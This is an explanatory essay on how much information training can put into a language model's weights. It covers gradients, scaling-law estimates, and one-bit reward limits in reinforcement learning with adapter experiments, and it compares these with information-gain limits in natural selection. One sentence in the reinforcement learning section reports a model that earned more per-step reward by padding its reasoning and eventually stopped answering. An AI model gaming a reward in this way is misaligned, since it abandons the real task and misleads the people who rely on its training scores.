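Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 3/4 and "Sydney" 1/4. Anyone with the current weights can calculate both possible gradients in advance, each consisting of 405 billion numbers. Seeing the actual gradient reveals only which word came next. This conveys 0.4 bits if it was "Canberra" and 2 bits if it was "Sydney", or 0.81 bits on average if the model's probabilities are correct. With the full vocabulary there are 128,000 possible gradients, so the average can't exceed 17 bits.

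The general rule is the data processing inequality. If a procedure, fixed or random, calculates Y from X alone, then Y cannot contain more information than X about any third quantity Z:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(X; Z).

Given the current weights, the gradient is a function of the batch, so it can't convey more about the text than the batch contains. The "current weights" here have to include anything else the training program carries over from earlier steps, such as running averages of past gradients.

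A gradient can convey less information than the batch it is computed from. For example, it adds up the contributions of about 2,000 sequences, which erases their order. But the order accounts for only about 20,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the information in the batch.

The chain rule for mutual information extends the limit to the whole run. It allows the information from successive steps to be added up, as long as each step counts only what was not already in the weights. If X_t is the batch at step t and W_t the weights after it, then for a dataset D and T steps,

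I(D; W_T) ≤ sum over steps of I(X_t; W_t | W_(t−1)) ≤ sum over steps of the average surprise of X_t.

The last inequality holds because a model's average surprise is never lower than the entropy of what it predicts. The sum of surprises is also the average length of the prequential code, which transmits the text while the model trains on it.

The inequality limits only information about the training text. Computation can still produce structure for an observer with limited computing power, which is how Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero's knowledge of chess.

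### From 17 bits per token to less than 3

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives three successively lower ceilings on the information a token of text can convey. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Someone who knows how common each token is needs about 11 bits on average. A model that has also learned to use the preceding text needs about 3 bits for most of its training. The essay is mainly about how much less a reward conveys.

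The example model's loss at the end of training would be 2.61 bits per token with Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants and 2.73 with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Both sets of constants come from models trained on different text and with a different vocabulary from the example model's, so the real loss may differ somewhat. The average loss over the run is only slightly higher than the final loss because the early stage with high losses is short.

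| Already known before the token arrives | Bits per token | Total for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary | 17 | 2.7 × 10^14 |
| How common each token is | About 11 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| Everything the current model predicts | About 2.7 | 4.1 to 4.3 × 10^13 |

The model's file can hold only 0.42 bits per training token, so the final weights can contain less than a sixth of the information the gradients could have conveyed.

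In its essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which it estimates has about 10^12 parameters and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. This gives about 3 bits of storage per token, but only if each parameter counts as about 30 bits, which is roughly the size of a file that stores each weight in 32 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-4 could store only about 0.4 bits per token. The Initiative also warns that training may not reach the ceiling and that a model may not make the best use of the information it receives.

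### What the weights keep

The updates to a system can convey far more information than its final state contains. Suppose a program reads 1,000 fair coin tosses and stores only the number of heads so far. Comparing the count before and after each toss reveals the result, so the updates convey 1,000 bits in total. The final count contains only about 6 bits, because it is nearly always close to 500. The last toss conveys 1 bit but adds only about 0.0007 bits to the information in the count.

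Most of a language model's surprise also comes from things that no amount of training would make predictable. The loss formula gives a rough breakdown for the example model. With the unrounded constants, the 2.61 bits at the end of training consist of

- 2.44 bits that would remain with unlimited parameters and data,
- 0.07 bits due to the limited number of parameters, and
- 0.10 bits due to the limited amount of training text.

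The 2.44 bits may overstate the entropy, because even an unlimited model of this type might not predict the text perfectly. More text could remove at most the last 0.10 bits, and a single token removes almost none of that.

### The gain from one more token

The area between the loss curve and the final loss, which estimates how much structure the model has learned, is b/(1−b) × D0^b × D^(1−b) nats after D tokens. Differentiating with respect to D gives the gain from one more token:

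gain = b × (D0/D)^b.

The new token adds almost no area of its own, because its expected loss is already at the final level. But training on it lowers that level by b × (D0/D)^b / D. This widens the gap for each of the D earlier tokens by the same amount, so the total gain is D times that, or b × (D0/D)^b.

At the end of the example run, (D0/D)^b is 0.0716 nats with the unrounded constants. Multiplying by b = 0.2849 gives 0.020 nats, or 0.029 bits. The refit gives 0.016 bits. The table shows how the gain shrinks during training, assuming the formula holds for a model this large.

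| Tokens seen | Surprise at the next token (bits) | Gain, unrounded constants (bits) | Gain, refit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.1 to 4.2 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1 trillion | 2.7 to 2.8 | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| 15.6 trillion | 2.6 to 2.7 | 0.029 | 0.016 |

The gain falls by about half with every tenfold increase in data, from more than 10% of the surprise after a billion tokens to about 1% or less by the end of the run.

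Choosing different constants changes the final gain by almost a factor of two. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a standard error of 0.02 for b, and D0 is also uncertain.

The estimated gain may also be too high because it is calculated from the area. For models with about a billion parameters, the area is five or six times the length of the requential code that Qiu and colleagues measured. If the same factor applied here, the gain at the end of the run would be 0.003 to 0.005 bits per token.

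However, the gain leaves out memorized details, as the area does, and a single memorized token could leave several bits in the weights.

### Mutual information and generalization

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treated training as a noisy channel with the dataset as its input and the weights as its output. They proved that the less information passes through this channel, the closer the training loss must be to the loss on new data. For n independent examples, the average gap between the two is at most

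√(2R² × I(D; W) / n),

where I(D; W) is the mutual information in nats and R measures how widely the loss can vary between examples. For an error rate, where each answer counts as 0 or 1, R is at most 1/2. If a classifier's weights contain 1,000 nats (about 1,440 bits) about 50,000 training images, its error rate on new images is on average at most 10 percentage points higher than on the training images.

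The proof compares the weights' loss on the training set with their loss on a separate dataset from the same source. If the weights were independent of the training set, the two losses would be equal on average. Mutual information measures how far the weights and training set are from being independent, so it limits the average difference between the losses.

This theorem gives no useful limit on the error gap for ordinary deterministic training. The mutual information between the weights and the dataset then usually equals the dataset's entropy, so the limit exceeds 100 percentage points once each example contains more than 2 nats. Adding noise to the weights at every step solves this problem.

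### A limit for each noisy step

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, studied training in which each step has the form

new weights = old weights − η × gradient + noise.

Here η is the step size, no gradient is longer than L, and the noise added to each of the d weights is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They used the chain rule to add up the information from each step, and proved that one step conveys at most

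(d/2) × ln(1 + η²L² / (dσ²)) nats.

Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise has the same form. Each weight acts as a separate channel, and the fraction is the average squared change in the weight divided by the variance of the noise.

For example, suppose the longest possible step, ηL, is 0.1 and the noise σ is 0.01. With one weight, a step can convey at most 3.3 bits. Spreading a step of the same length over 100 weights raises the limit to 50 bits, and over a million weights, to 72. Adding more weights makes almost no difference, because the limit cannot exceed η²L²/(2σ²), which is 50 nats or 72 bits. With more weights, the gradient can point in more directions, but the change in each weight is harder to distinguish from the noise.

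Combining this with Xu and Raginsky's theorem limits the average gap between training loss and loss on new data to

√(R²/n × sum over steps of η²L²/σ²).

The result also applies to averages of the weights from different steps and to training with momentum, if there is noise in the running averages as well. It does not cover ordinary gradient descent, which adds no noise.

### How loose the limits are

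The sum grows with every step, even after the model has stopped learning. With 50,000 images and noise as large as the longest possible step (σ = ηL), the limit on the error gap is 22 percentage points after 10,000 steps and 71 after 100,000. The coin counter has the same problem, since its updates add up to 1,000 bits but the final count holds only 6.

In stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the variance of the noise usually equals the step size. If the step size also shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, the sum grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

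The limit also depends on the type of noise. Pensia and colleagues obtained a limit of d × ln(1 + L) nats per step for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius η. If L is 1, this is one bit per weight per step, which for the example model would be nearly 10,000 times the surprise of a 16-million-token batch.

In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019), Bu, Zou and Veeravalli replaced the information about the whole dataset with the information about each example separately. This gives a tighter bound that is also easier to estimate. The coin counter's final value contains about 6 bits about all 1,000 tosses together, but only 0.0007 bits about any one toss, which adds up to 0.7 bits over all of them. Using 0.7 bits instead of 6 would lower the bound to about a third of its value.

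Another weakness is that Pensia and colleagues' formula counts the full length of the gradient, including the predictable part. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) used some of the training examples to predict each gradient, so that only the prediction error counts. Because the length is squared, an error a tenth as long as the gradient counts for a hundredth as much. In their experiments, the terms in the new bound were orders of magnitude smaller than those based on squared gradient lengths.

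*Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) uses the same setting as Harutyunyan and colleagues, in which a coin toss picks each training example from a pair. The weights always contain less information about the tosses than about the whole dataset. During training, the weights provide partial information about earlier tosses, which the method uses to predict later gradients more accurately. The resulting bound for Langevin dynamics was tighter than earlier ones in experiments. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), researchers have since developed bounds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

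Near the end of the example model's training, a batch of 16 million tokens has a surprise of about 42 million bits. For Pensia and colleagues' limit to be lower than that, the noise in each weight would have to be about 80 times as large as the typical change that the gradient makes to it, even if L were no larger than the length of the actual gradient. Ordinary training adds no such noise, so the batch's surprise is the more useful limit.

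## What a reward can convey: reinforcement learning experiments

When a language model trains on text, the text supplies a correct next token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer and receives a score only at the end, so one score covers thousands of tokens, much as an organism's reproductive success covers all its genes. Developers use this kind of training to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, usually after ordinary training on text.

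### How a mark changes the weights

The most common methods for language models use policy gradients. The model makes several attempts at a question, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Subtracting the average reward for that question gives the "advantage" of each attempt. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Each attempt then changes the weights by

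step size × advantage × gradient of the attempt's log-probability.

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the weights stay the same. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the experiments below used, usually also divides the advantages by their standard deviation.

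### At most one bit per attempt

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman derived a limit on what such an update can convey. The gradient contains one number for every trained weight, but anyone who has the current weights and the attempt can calculate it without knowing the reward. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so by the data processing inequality, the update can't convey more about what the checking program rewards than the advantage does.

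For one attempt with a success rate of p, a right-or-wrong mark conveys at most its entropy:

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)).

The table compares this with seeing the correct answer, for a question whose answer is a single token.

| Probability of the correct answer | Most a mark conveys on average (bits) | Surprise at seeing the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
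| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 128,000 (a random token) | 0.00014 | 17 |

A pass-or-fail reward conveys the most information when success and failure are equally likely. When success is rare, each failure is expected and so conveys little, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that can already solve some of the problems, and training on text provides such a model.

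The large numbers in the last column apply only if someone else has already found the answer. With a success rate of 1%, finding one correct answer by trial and error takes 100 attempts on average. Spread over those attempts, the answer's 6.6 bits come to 0.066 bits per attempt, slightly less than the 0.08 bits that a mark can convey.

One of Schulman's experiments used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the marks could convey about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The limit is lower if each problem has a single correct answer. The 32 attempts at a problem give at most 32 different answers, and either one of these is correct or none is. That leaves at most 33 possibilities, so the marks convey at most log2(33), or about 5 bits, per problem and about 50,000 bits in total.

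### Bits per token of reasoning

Toby Ord's 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative divides this limit by the number of tokens in an attempt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens per problem in a difficult mathematics competition. If each attempt takes more than 10,000 tokens, a mark conveys less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that an attempt at a task that would take a person about an hour and a half might use a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. By comparison, ordinary text conveys up to about 3 bits per token.

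These figures are ceilings, and the one for text is especially loose. By the previous section's estimates, the example model gained only about 0.003 to 0.03 bits from one more token at the end of its run. Using that gain instead of the 3-bit ceiling reduces text's advantage by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000, though the advantage would still be large for million-token attempts.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits models' breadth more than their skill at the tasks they were trained on. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Training on text, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind.

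### Small adapters are enough

Schulman used the bit count to predict that reinforcement learning would need only a small adapter. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 LoRA adapter has about 3 million weights, almost ten times the 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines trained adapters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set, trying several learning rates. The best rank-1 adapters matched the accuracy of training all 8 billion weights. In supervised training, where the model learns from example answers, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity.

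This fits the bit count but tests it only loosely, because the adapters had much more capacity than they needed. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a student project at Stanford, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with either one score per attempt or one of two richer rewards, a score for every reasoning step or a score for every token based on a larger model's probabilities. Rank-1 adapters matched full training in all three cases, and Gernitis concluded that the information in the reward does not determine how large an adapter has to be.

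However, each run included only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, for a total of fewer than 2.5 million tokens. In the random-token experiments by Tan and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size stored about 2.3 million bits. Even if every token's score had conveyed one bit, the scores from a whole run would barely have filled the adapter.

Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems. Training with one mark per attempt, which conveyed at most 1,600 bits in total, raised this to 52%. Per-token scores raised it to only 43%, probably because they rewarded resemblance to the larger model instead of correct answers. With per-step scores, accuracy rose to 48% and then fell to zero, because the model earned more reward by adding steps and eventually stopped giving answers.

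### Thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used a far smaller adapter, TinyLoRA. TinyLoRA finds the main directions in which each of the model's weight tables acts and changes how strongly the table combines them. A few trained numbers, each multiplying a fixed random pattern, determine the change, and different layers can share the same numbers.

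Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, the update takes up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

Part of the 15-point gain may depend on how the researchers tested the model. In another experiment, they trained on harder problems and took the untrained model's scores from an earlier study, which put its GSM8K accuracy at 88.2%. Training the 13 numbers then added only 3.6 points on GSM8K, but much more on harder tests. The last column below gives the average score across GSM8K and five harder tests.

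| Numbers trained | Size of update (bits) | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 120 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training only the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training every weight. The 208 bits describe only the change from the pretrained model, which had already learned a lot of mathematics. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge needed to solve the problems, and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

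The update also kept only a small part of the information the marks could have conveyed. Training on GSM8K made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 attempts in total. At one bit per attempt, the marks could have conveyed 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the size of the update.

Such tiny updates worked less well on Llama models, which generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy. This may be because Qwen models saw similar problems during pretraining. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones.

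All these tests were in mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) found in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that small updates also work in programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a larger adapter with reinforcement learning. This "teacher" then gave feedback on every token written by a "student" with a TinyLoRA adapter. They then rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five levels, so each number takes about 2.3 bits to store.

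The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the compressed updates had to fit into a few kilobytes, less than 1/500 the size of a rank-1 adapter. Because the compressed updates were so small, Zhu and colleagues could use a PAC-Bayes bound to guarantee that accuracy on new questions from the same source was 9% to 51% higher than the untrained model's.

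### Secrets that rewards did not teach

To compare what supervised training and reinforcement learning store, Tan and colleagues put secrets in the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. One secret was a made-up user's code, a random two-digit number such as 49. The question didn't contain the code, so the model could answer correctly only by guessing or by storing the code in its adapter. Supervised training showed the model the correct answer, while reinforcement learning showed it only its own guesses and their scores.

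Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none of either. During reinforcement learning, the model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so its reward on those questions was always zero.

The result for two-digit codes is more surprising, because the model guessed some of them correctly. It made 1,536 guesses for each of the most frequently repeated secrets, and between 0 and 10 were right. The initial surprisal of the correct answer was 9.1 bits on average, equivalent to a success rate of about 1 in 550. At that rate, 1,536 marks could convey up to about 30 bits, more than enough for a 6.6-bit code. Someone keeping a list of guesses and marks would have known the code after the first success.

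Policy-gradient training keeps no such list. Each success makes the correct answer only slightly more likely, and the average surprise for these two-digit codes fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits. Tan and colleagues count a code as stored only to the extent that its surprise falls below 6.6 bits, the surprise of a uniform guess. Training therefore failed on these codes partly because the method learned slowly from its rewards, and not only because the rewards could convey little information.

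### Information from the model's own attempts

The limit of one bit per attempt applies only to information about what the checking program rewards. The update also depends on the attempt itself, which includes the model's random choices. If these choices have an entropy of 0.3 bits per token, a 10,000-token attempt contains 3,000 bits. These bits come from a random number generator, like the search order in the worn lock example, so they can add to the stored information without adding to the selected information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that most of them cancel out over many attempts because they have no consistent connection with the reward.

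Training a model on its own attempts can still store information about particular training examples in the weights. Tan and colleagues also trained the same small model on three-digit addition, where supervised training and reinforcement learning each raised its accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They measured how much more the adapter had improved at predicting answers from its training set than answers to new sums. After subtracting the corresponding difference for adapters trained on other sums, they found that supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning about 57.

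The 57 bits are within the limit. The model made 48,000 attempts, and at success rates between 77% and 94%, the marks on them could convey roughly 16,000 to 37,000 bits. The model already produced most of the correct sums, so training repeatedly rewarded the same full answers. The secret codes were much harder to learn because the model rarely or never produced them.

### Richer rewards

A program that scores partial success can convey more than one bit. With 16 equally likely scores, a reward could convey 4 bits, and a score stored in 32 bits could convey at most 32. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. With feedback on every token, the maximum increases in proportion to the length of the attempt. Thinking Machines reported that training with per-token feedback from a stronger model was 50 to 100 times faster than training that rewarded only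 the final result.

Other methods could also learn from what happens during an attempt. For example, an agent that learns to predict how a computer will respond to its commands gets information from every response, even if the attempt fails. Thinking Machines notes that the limit of one bit per attempt may therefore apply only to policy-gradient methods.

### Why a few bits can change so much

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model in a few hundred steps, which is hard to explain if the number of bits in the training signal determines how much the model improves. One explanation is that all the bits in a reward are about success at the task, while most of the bits in a text are about incidental wording, which supervised training also has to fit. On this account, a few bits about success are enough when the pretrained model is already close to solving the problem, but they couldn't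 teach it a language from scratch.

The experiments support much of this account. Reinforcement learning made better use of 13 trained parameters than supervised training did. On addition, it matched the accuracy of supervised training while storing less than a third as much information about particular examples.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning to see which choices the training changes. While the original model wrote solutions to math problems, they recorded which token the trained model would have chosen at each position. The two models' choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's choice was nearly always among the original model's top five. Where the choices differed, the original model was less certain, with 8 to 13 times the entropy it had elsewhere.

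When the researchers substituted the trained model's choice wherever it disagreed with the original model, they got exactly the trained model's accuracy. This was inevitable because both models always chose their most likely token, so the corrected text was what the trained model would have written. The researchers got better evidence by using the trained model's choices only where the original model's entropy was above a fixed threshold, which changed 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair of models, came close in another and recovered a substantial part of the gain in the other two.

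Akgül and colleagues then tried to get the same improvement with far less training. They collected a few hundred attempts at problems that the original model solved only some of the time. The marks for these attempts convey at most a few hundred bits, and the team used them to adjust the model's choices, mainly at the uncertain positions. On six sets of math problems, the resulting models did as well as or better than models trained with full reinforcement learning.

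But dense feedback can also help. When Zhu and colleagues trained TinyLoRA adapters with rewards alone, the final reward was about 10% lower than when a teacher gave feedback on every token. The teacher's feedback was on the student's own attempts, whereas ordinary supervised training uses answers that someone else wrote. The number of bits in the feedback may therefore matter less than what the feedback is about and whose attempts it applies to.

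Rewards are also less precise than this account suggests. Rewarding a correct answer makes the tokens before it more likely, including irrelevant remarks and mistakes that happened to do no harm. Training can distinguish these from the steps that led to success only over repeated attempts.

### The example model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, on about 5.3 million attempts. The same number of attempts could give the example model at most 5.3 million bits about the rewards. That is about 660 kilobytes, or one bit for every 76,000 weights. If each question had a single correct answer and the model attempted it 16 times, as in DeepSeek's training, the limit would fall to about 1.4 million bits.

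The example model's requential code is, at a rough guess, 10^11 bits long, about 20,000 times the higher limit. The model would need at least 100 billion attempts for marks to convey that much. At 10,000 tokens each, these attempts would take 10^15 tokens, 64 times as many as Meta used to train the model on text.

These ratios are a poor guide to how much the model would improve. An update of 208 bits raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six mathematics tests by almost 10 points. In the addition experiment, supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, but those bits did not improve the model's accuracy on new sums.

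## Theory of selection: how many bits a population can gain per generation

Natural selection, like reinforcement learning, relies only on a coarse signal. In natural selection, this is the number of surviving offspring each individual leaves. Biologists have long disagreed about how many bits a whole population can gain from this signal per generation. Some calculations give about one bit, and others give hundreds.

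Genes come in different versions, called alleles. An allele that spreads to every member of a population has reached fixation. Allele frequencies change by chance as well as by selection, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. This genetic drift is strongest in small populations. Without selection, an allele's chance of fixation equals its current frequency, so a single copy among 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Mutation creates new alleles, and recombination during sexual reproduction mixes the alleles of two parents. Most of the calculations below assume one copy of each gene per individual, although people and other animals have two.

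### Haldane's cost and Kimura's bits

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for natural selection to replace one allele in a population with a better one. Suppose a quarter of the population carries the better allele, and carriers leave twice as many offspring as non-carriers. If a non-carrier leaves 1 offspring, the average is 1.25. Carriers leave 2/1.25 = 1.6 times the average, so their share rises from 25% to 40%. In the next generation the average is 1.4, carriers leave 1.43 times the average, and their share rises to 57%.

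By the time the allele reaches fixation, these ratios must multiply to 4, because its share has grown from 1/4 to 1. In general, for an allele that starts at frequency p,

sum over generations of log2(best fitness / average fitness) = log2(1/p).

Each term measures how far the population's reproduction falls short of what it would be if everyone carried the better allele. In the example the terms are 0.68, 0.51, 0.35 and so on, which add up to 2 bits. The size of the allele's advantage doesn't affect the total, because a smaller advantage makes each term smaller but also means that fixation takes more generations.

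Haldane described the shortfall as deaths or failures to reproduce. He showed that the number of these "selective deaths" does not depend on the strength of selection (recounted in de Vladar and Barton, 2011, *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*). For an allele that starts in one of every 1,000 individuals, the total is about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) times the population size. An allele with a 1% advantage takes about 1,400 generations to go from 0.1% to 99.9%. An allele with a 10% advantage takes about 145, with nearly the same total number of selective deaths.

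In 1961 Motoo Kimura pointed out that this cost equals the information gained by fixing the allele. Fixing an allele with a starting frequency of 1 in 1,000 yields log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. If each pair of parents has four offspring and two survive to reproduce, the best fitness is at most twice the average, so the population can gain at most one bit per generation and would need at least ten generations to fix the allele.

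Haldane's cost also helped lead Kimura to the neutral theory of evolution. Fruit of Preterition's blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* explains that by 1968, molecules appeared to be changing too fast for a population to sustain the deaths required if selection drove every replacement. Kimura concluded that most replacements were neutral and had spread by drift, which requires no selective deaths.

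Kimura's relation assumes that the same allele is best throughout. It failed in laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* with mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. A more general measure of cost is regret, which is how much less a population has grown than it would have if all its members had belonged to the most successful lineage from the start. In an asexual population, the whole population is at least as large as that lineage. If the lineage started as a fraction p of the population, the population is therefore smaller than it would have been in that case by a factor of at most 1/p, and the regret is at most log2(1/p) bits. This holds even if the environment keeps changing. Prequential coding has the same kind of regret.

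### How two alleles can count for ten bits

Under Kimura's formula, selection between two alleles can contribute more than one bit, because the amount depends on the reference distribution. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) uses the distribution of outcomes without selection as the reference. If a new allele starts as one copy among 1,000 individuals, drift alone would fix it one time in 1,000. Selection strong enough to guarantee fixation makes that outcome 1,000 times more likely, a gain of about 10 bits.

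Over a much longer time, mutation can turn each allele into the other. If mutation is equally common in both directions, a population without selection is eventually equally likely to have either allele. Selection can add at most one bit relative to this baseline. For a DNA position, where any of four bases can occur, the maximum is two bits.

The ten bits therefore describe a single replacement that starts from a rare allele, while the one bit is what the gene stores in the long run. If the environment changed back and forth and the population replaced the allele ten times, with the new allele starting at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 each time, Kimura's formula would give a total of 100 bits, but the gene would still store at most one.

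Kimura's formula also assumes that fixation is certain, but most beneficial mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. For an allele that starts as one copy among N individuals and reaches fixation with probability f, Hledík and colleagues give the information gained as

f × log2(N × f) + (1 − f) × log2((1 − f) × N/(N − 1)).

If selection raises the chance of fixation from 0.1% to 2% in a population of 1,000, the result is only 0.06 bits on average.

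### Worden's limit and MacKay's model

According to de Vladar and Barton, Kimura's rule applies quite generally to asexual populations but fails with recombination. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Robert Worden defends a limit from a 1995 paper that was meant to cover sexual populations too. Worden measures information in visible traits. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the spread of its body weights halves.

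If each pair has n offspring on average, Worden's limit on the long-term gain is about log2(n/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. This total covers all the traits of the species, so any one trait typically gains a small fraction of a bit. Worden concedes that the proof isn't rigorous. A species can exceed the limit in the short term. For example, descendants of moles could regain working eyes if the genes for them had only been switched off.

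If this limit holds, the design of the brain could have gained at most about 100,000 bits (12 kilobytes) over the past 2 million years, or about 100,000 human generations. Worden concludes that most of the brain's design must be much older.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a simple model of how much information a population can gain per generation. Each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to roughly one bit per generation with mutation alone, but an amount proportional to √G with recombination. For a genome with 10^8 positions, the gain with recombination would be on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

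For example, random genomes with 10,000 positions have 5,000 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half of the genomes raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good positions. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genomes, and the next generation again has a standard deviation of about 50, so selection can add about 40 more. Without recombination, the descendants of a few good genomes take over the population, and further progress requires new mutations.

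### Correct positions and bits

The number of good positions gained can exceed the number of bits of information received. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an example in a comment on Yudkowsky (2007), *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. A student who knows nothing takes a true-or-false test, and a friend who has seen the answers can send only one bit. The friend tells the student which answer is more common, and the student gives that answer to every question. On a test with 10,000 randomly chosen answers, this adds about 40 correct answers on average.

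We can calculate the information in MacKay's genomes by comparing them with random ones. A position that is good with probability p, independently of the others, contains 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the entropy formula used for right-or-wrong marks in the previous section. After the first generation, p is 0.504 and the whole genome contains only 0.46 bits. The same increase in p adds more information when p is higher, so after ten generations, when p is 0.54, the genome contains 46 bits. In a very large population with free recombination, nearly every position would be good after about 200 generations, for a total of 10,000 bits, or an average of about 50 per generation.

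MacKay's model therefore exceeds the one-bit limit even when information is counted strictly, because deciding which half of a population reproduces involves many separate choices. A population of 1,000 can be split into equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors in about 2^995 ways, so the split can convey up to 995 bits. This is an upper limit because not all of that information ends up in the allele frequencies, an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, raised to a similar calculation by Wei Dai.

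### Do gene effects add up?

Worden's main criticism is that MacKay's additive fitness is biologically absurd. Many enzymes work together in a chain of chemical reactions, and if one fails completely, the others are useless, so their effects should multiply. Changing a gene one letter at a time also doesn't steadily improve the protein it encodes, because how a protein folds depends on its whole sequence.

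Having fitness effects multiply makes little difference to the model by itself. If each good position multiplies fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good positions are still the fittest, and the same half survives. The criticism is much stronger when an allele is good in combination with some alleles and bad with others, which is a form of epistasis.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, use a standard model to describe how much interactions between genome positions can matter. A population starts with a random genome and accepts beneficial mutations until no single change would improve it. If the positions don't interact, the population reaches the best possible genome, changing about 75% of the positions on the way. If every position affects the value of every other, a genome with 5 million positions stops improving after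 only about 17 mutations, because the population is stuck on a minor peak where any single change is harmful.

At that point, selection acts against changes at every position, even though it has left nearly all of them unaltered. Counting two bits for each position under selection would give 10 million bits for a genome that is still almost entirely random. Real organisms lie between these extremes, because interactions between genes are widespread but rarely complete.

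Worden also points out that MacKay's population starts with good alleles at half of its positions, whereas finding a good allele in nature can take many generations. MacKay's rate is therefore most plausible for traits such as height, where many alleles with small effects already exist in the population. The evolution of a new organ could be far slower. Neither point proves that Worden's figure is an upper limit for sexual populations.

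### The 25-megabyte ceiling

Mutations also damage the information a population already has. Yudkowsky tried to calculate the amount of information that selection could protect, using the principle "one mutation, one death". A harmful mutation that kills one in 10,000 of its carriers can spread to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death, while a lethal mutation kills its first carrier. In both cases, removing one new mutation takes about one death.

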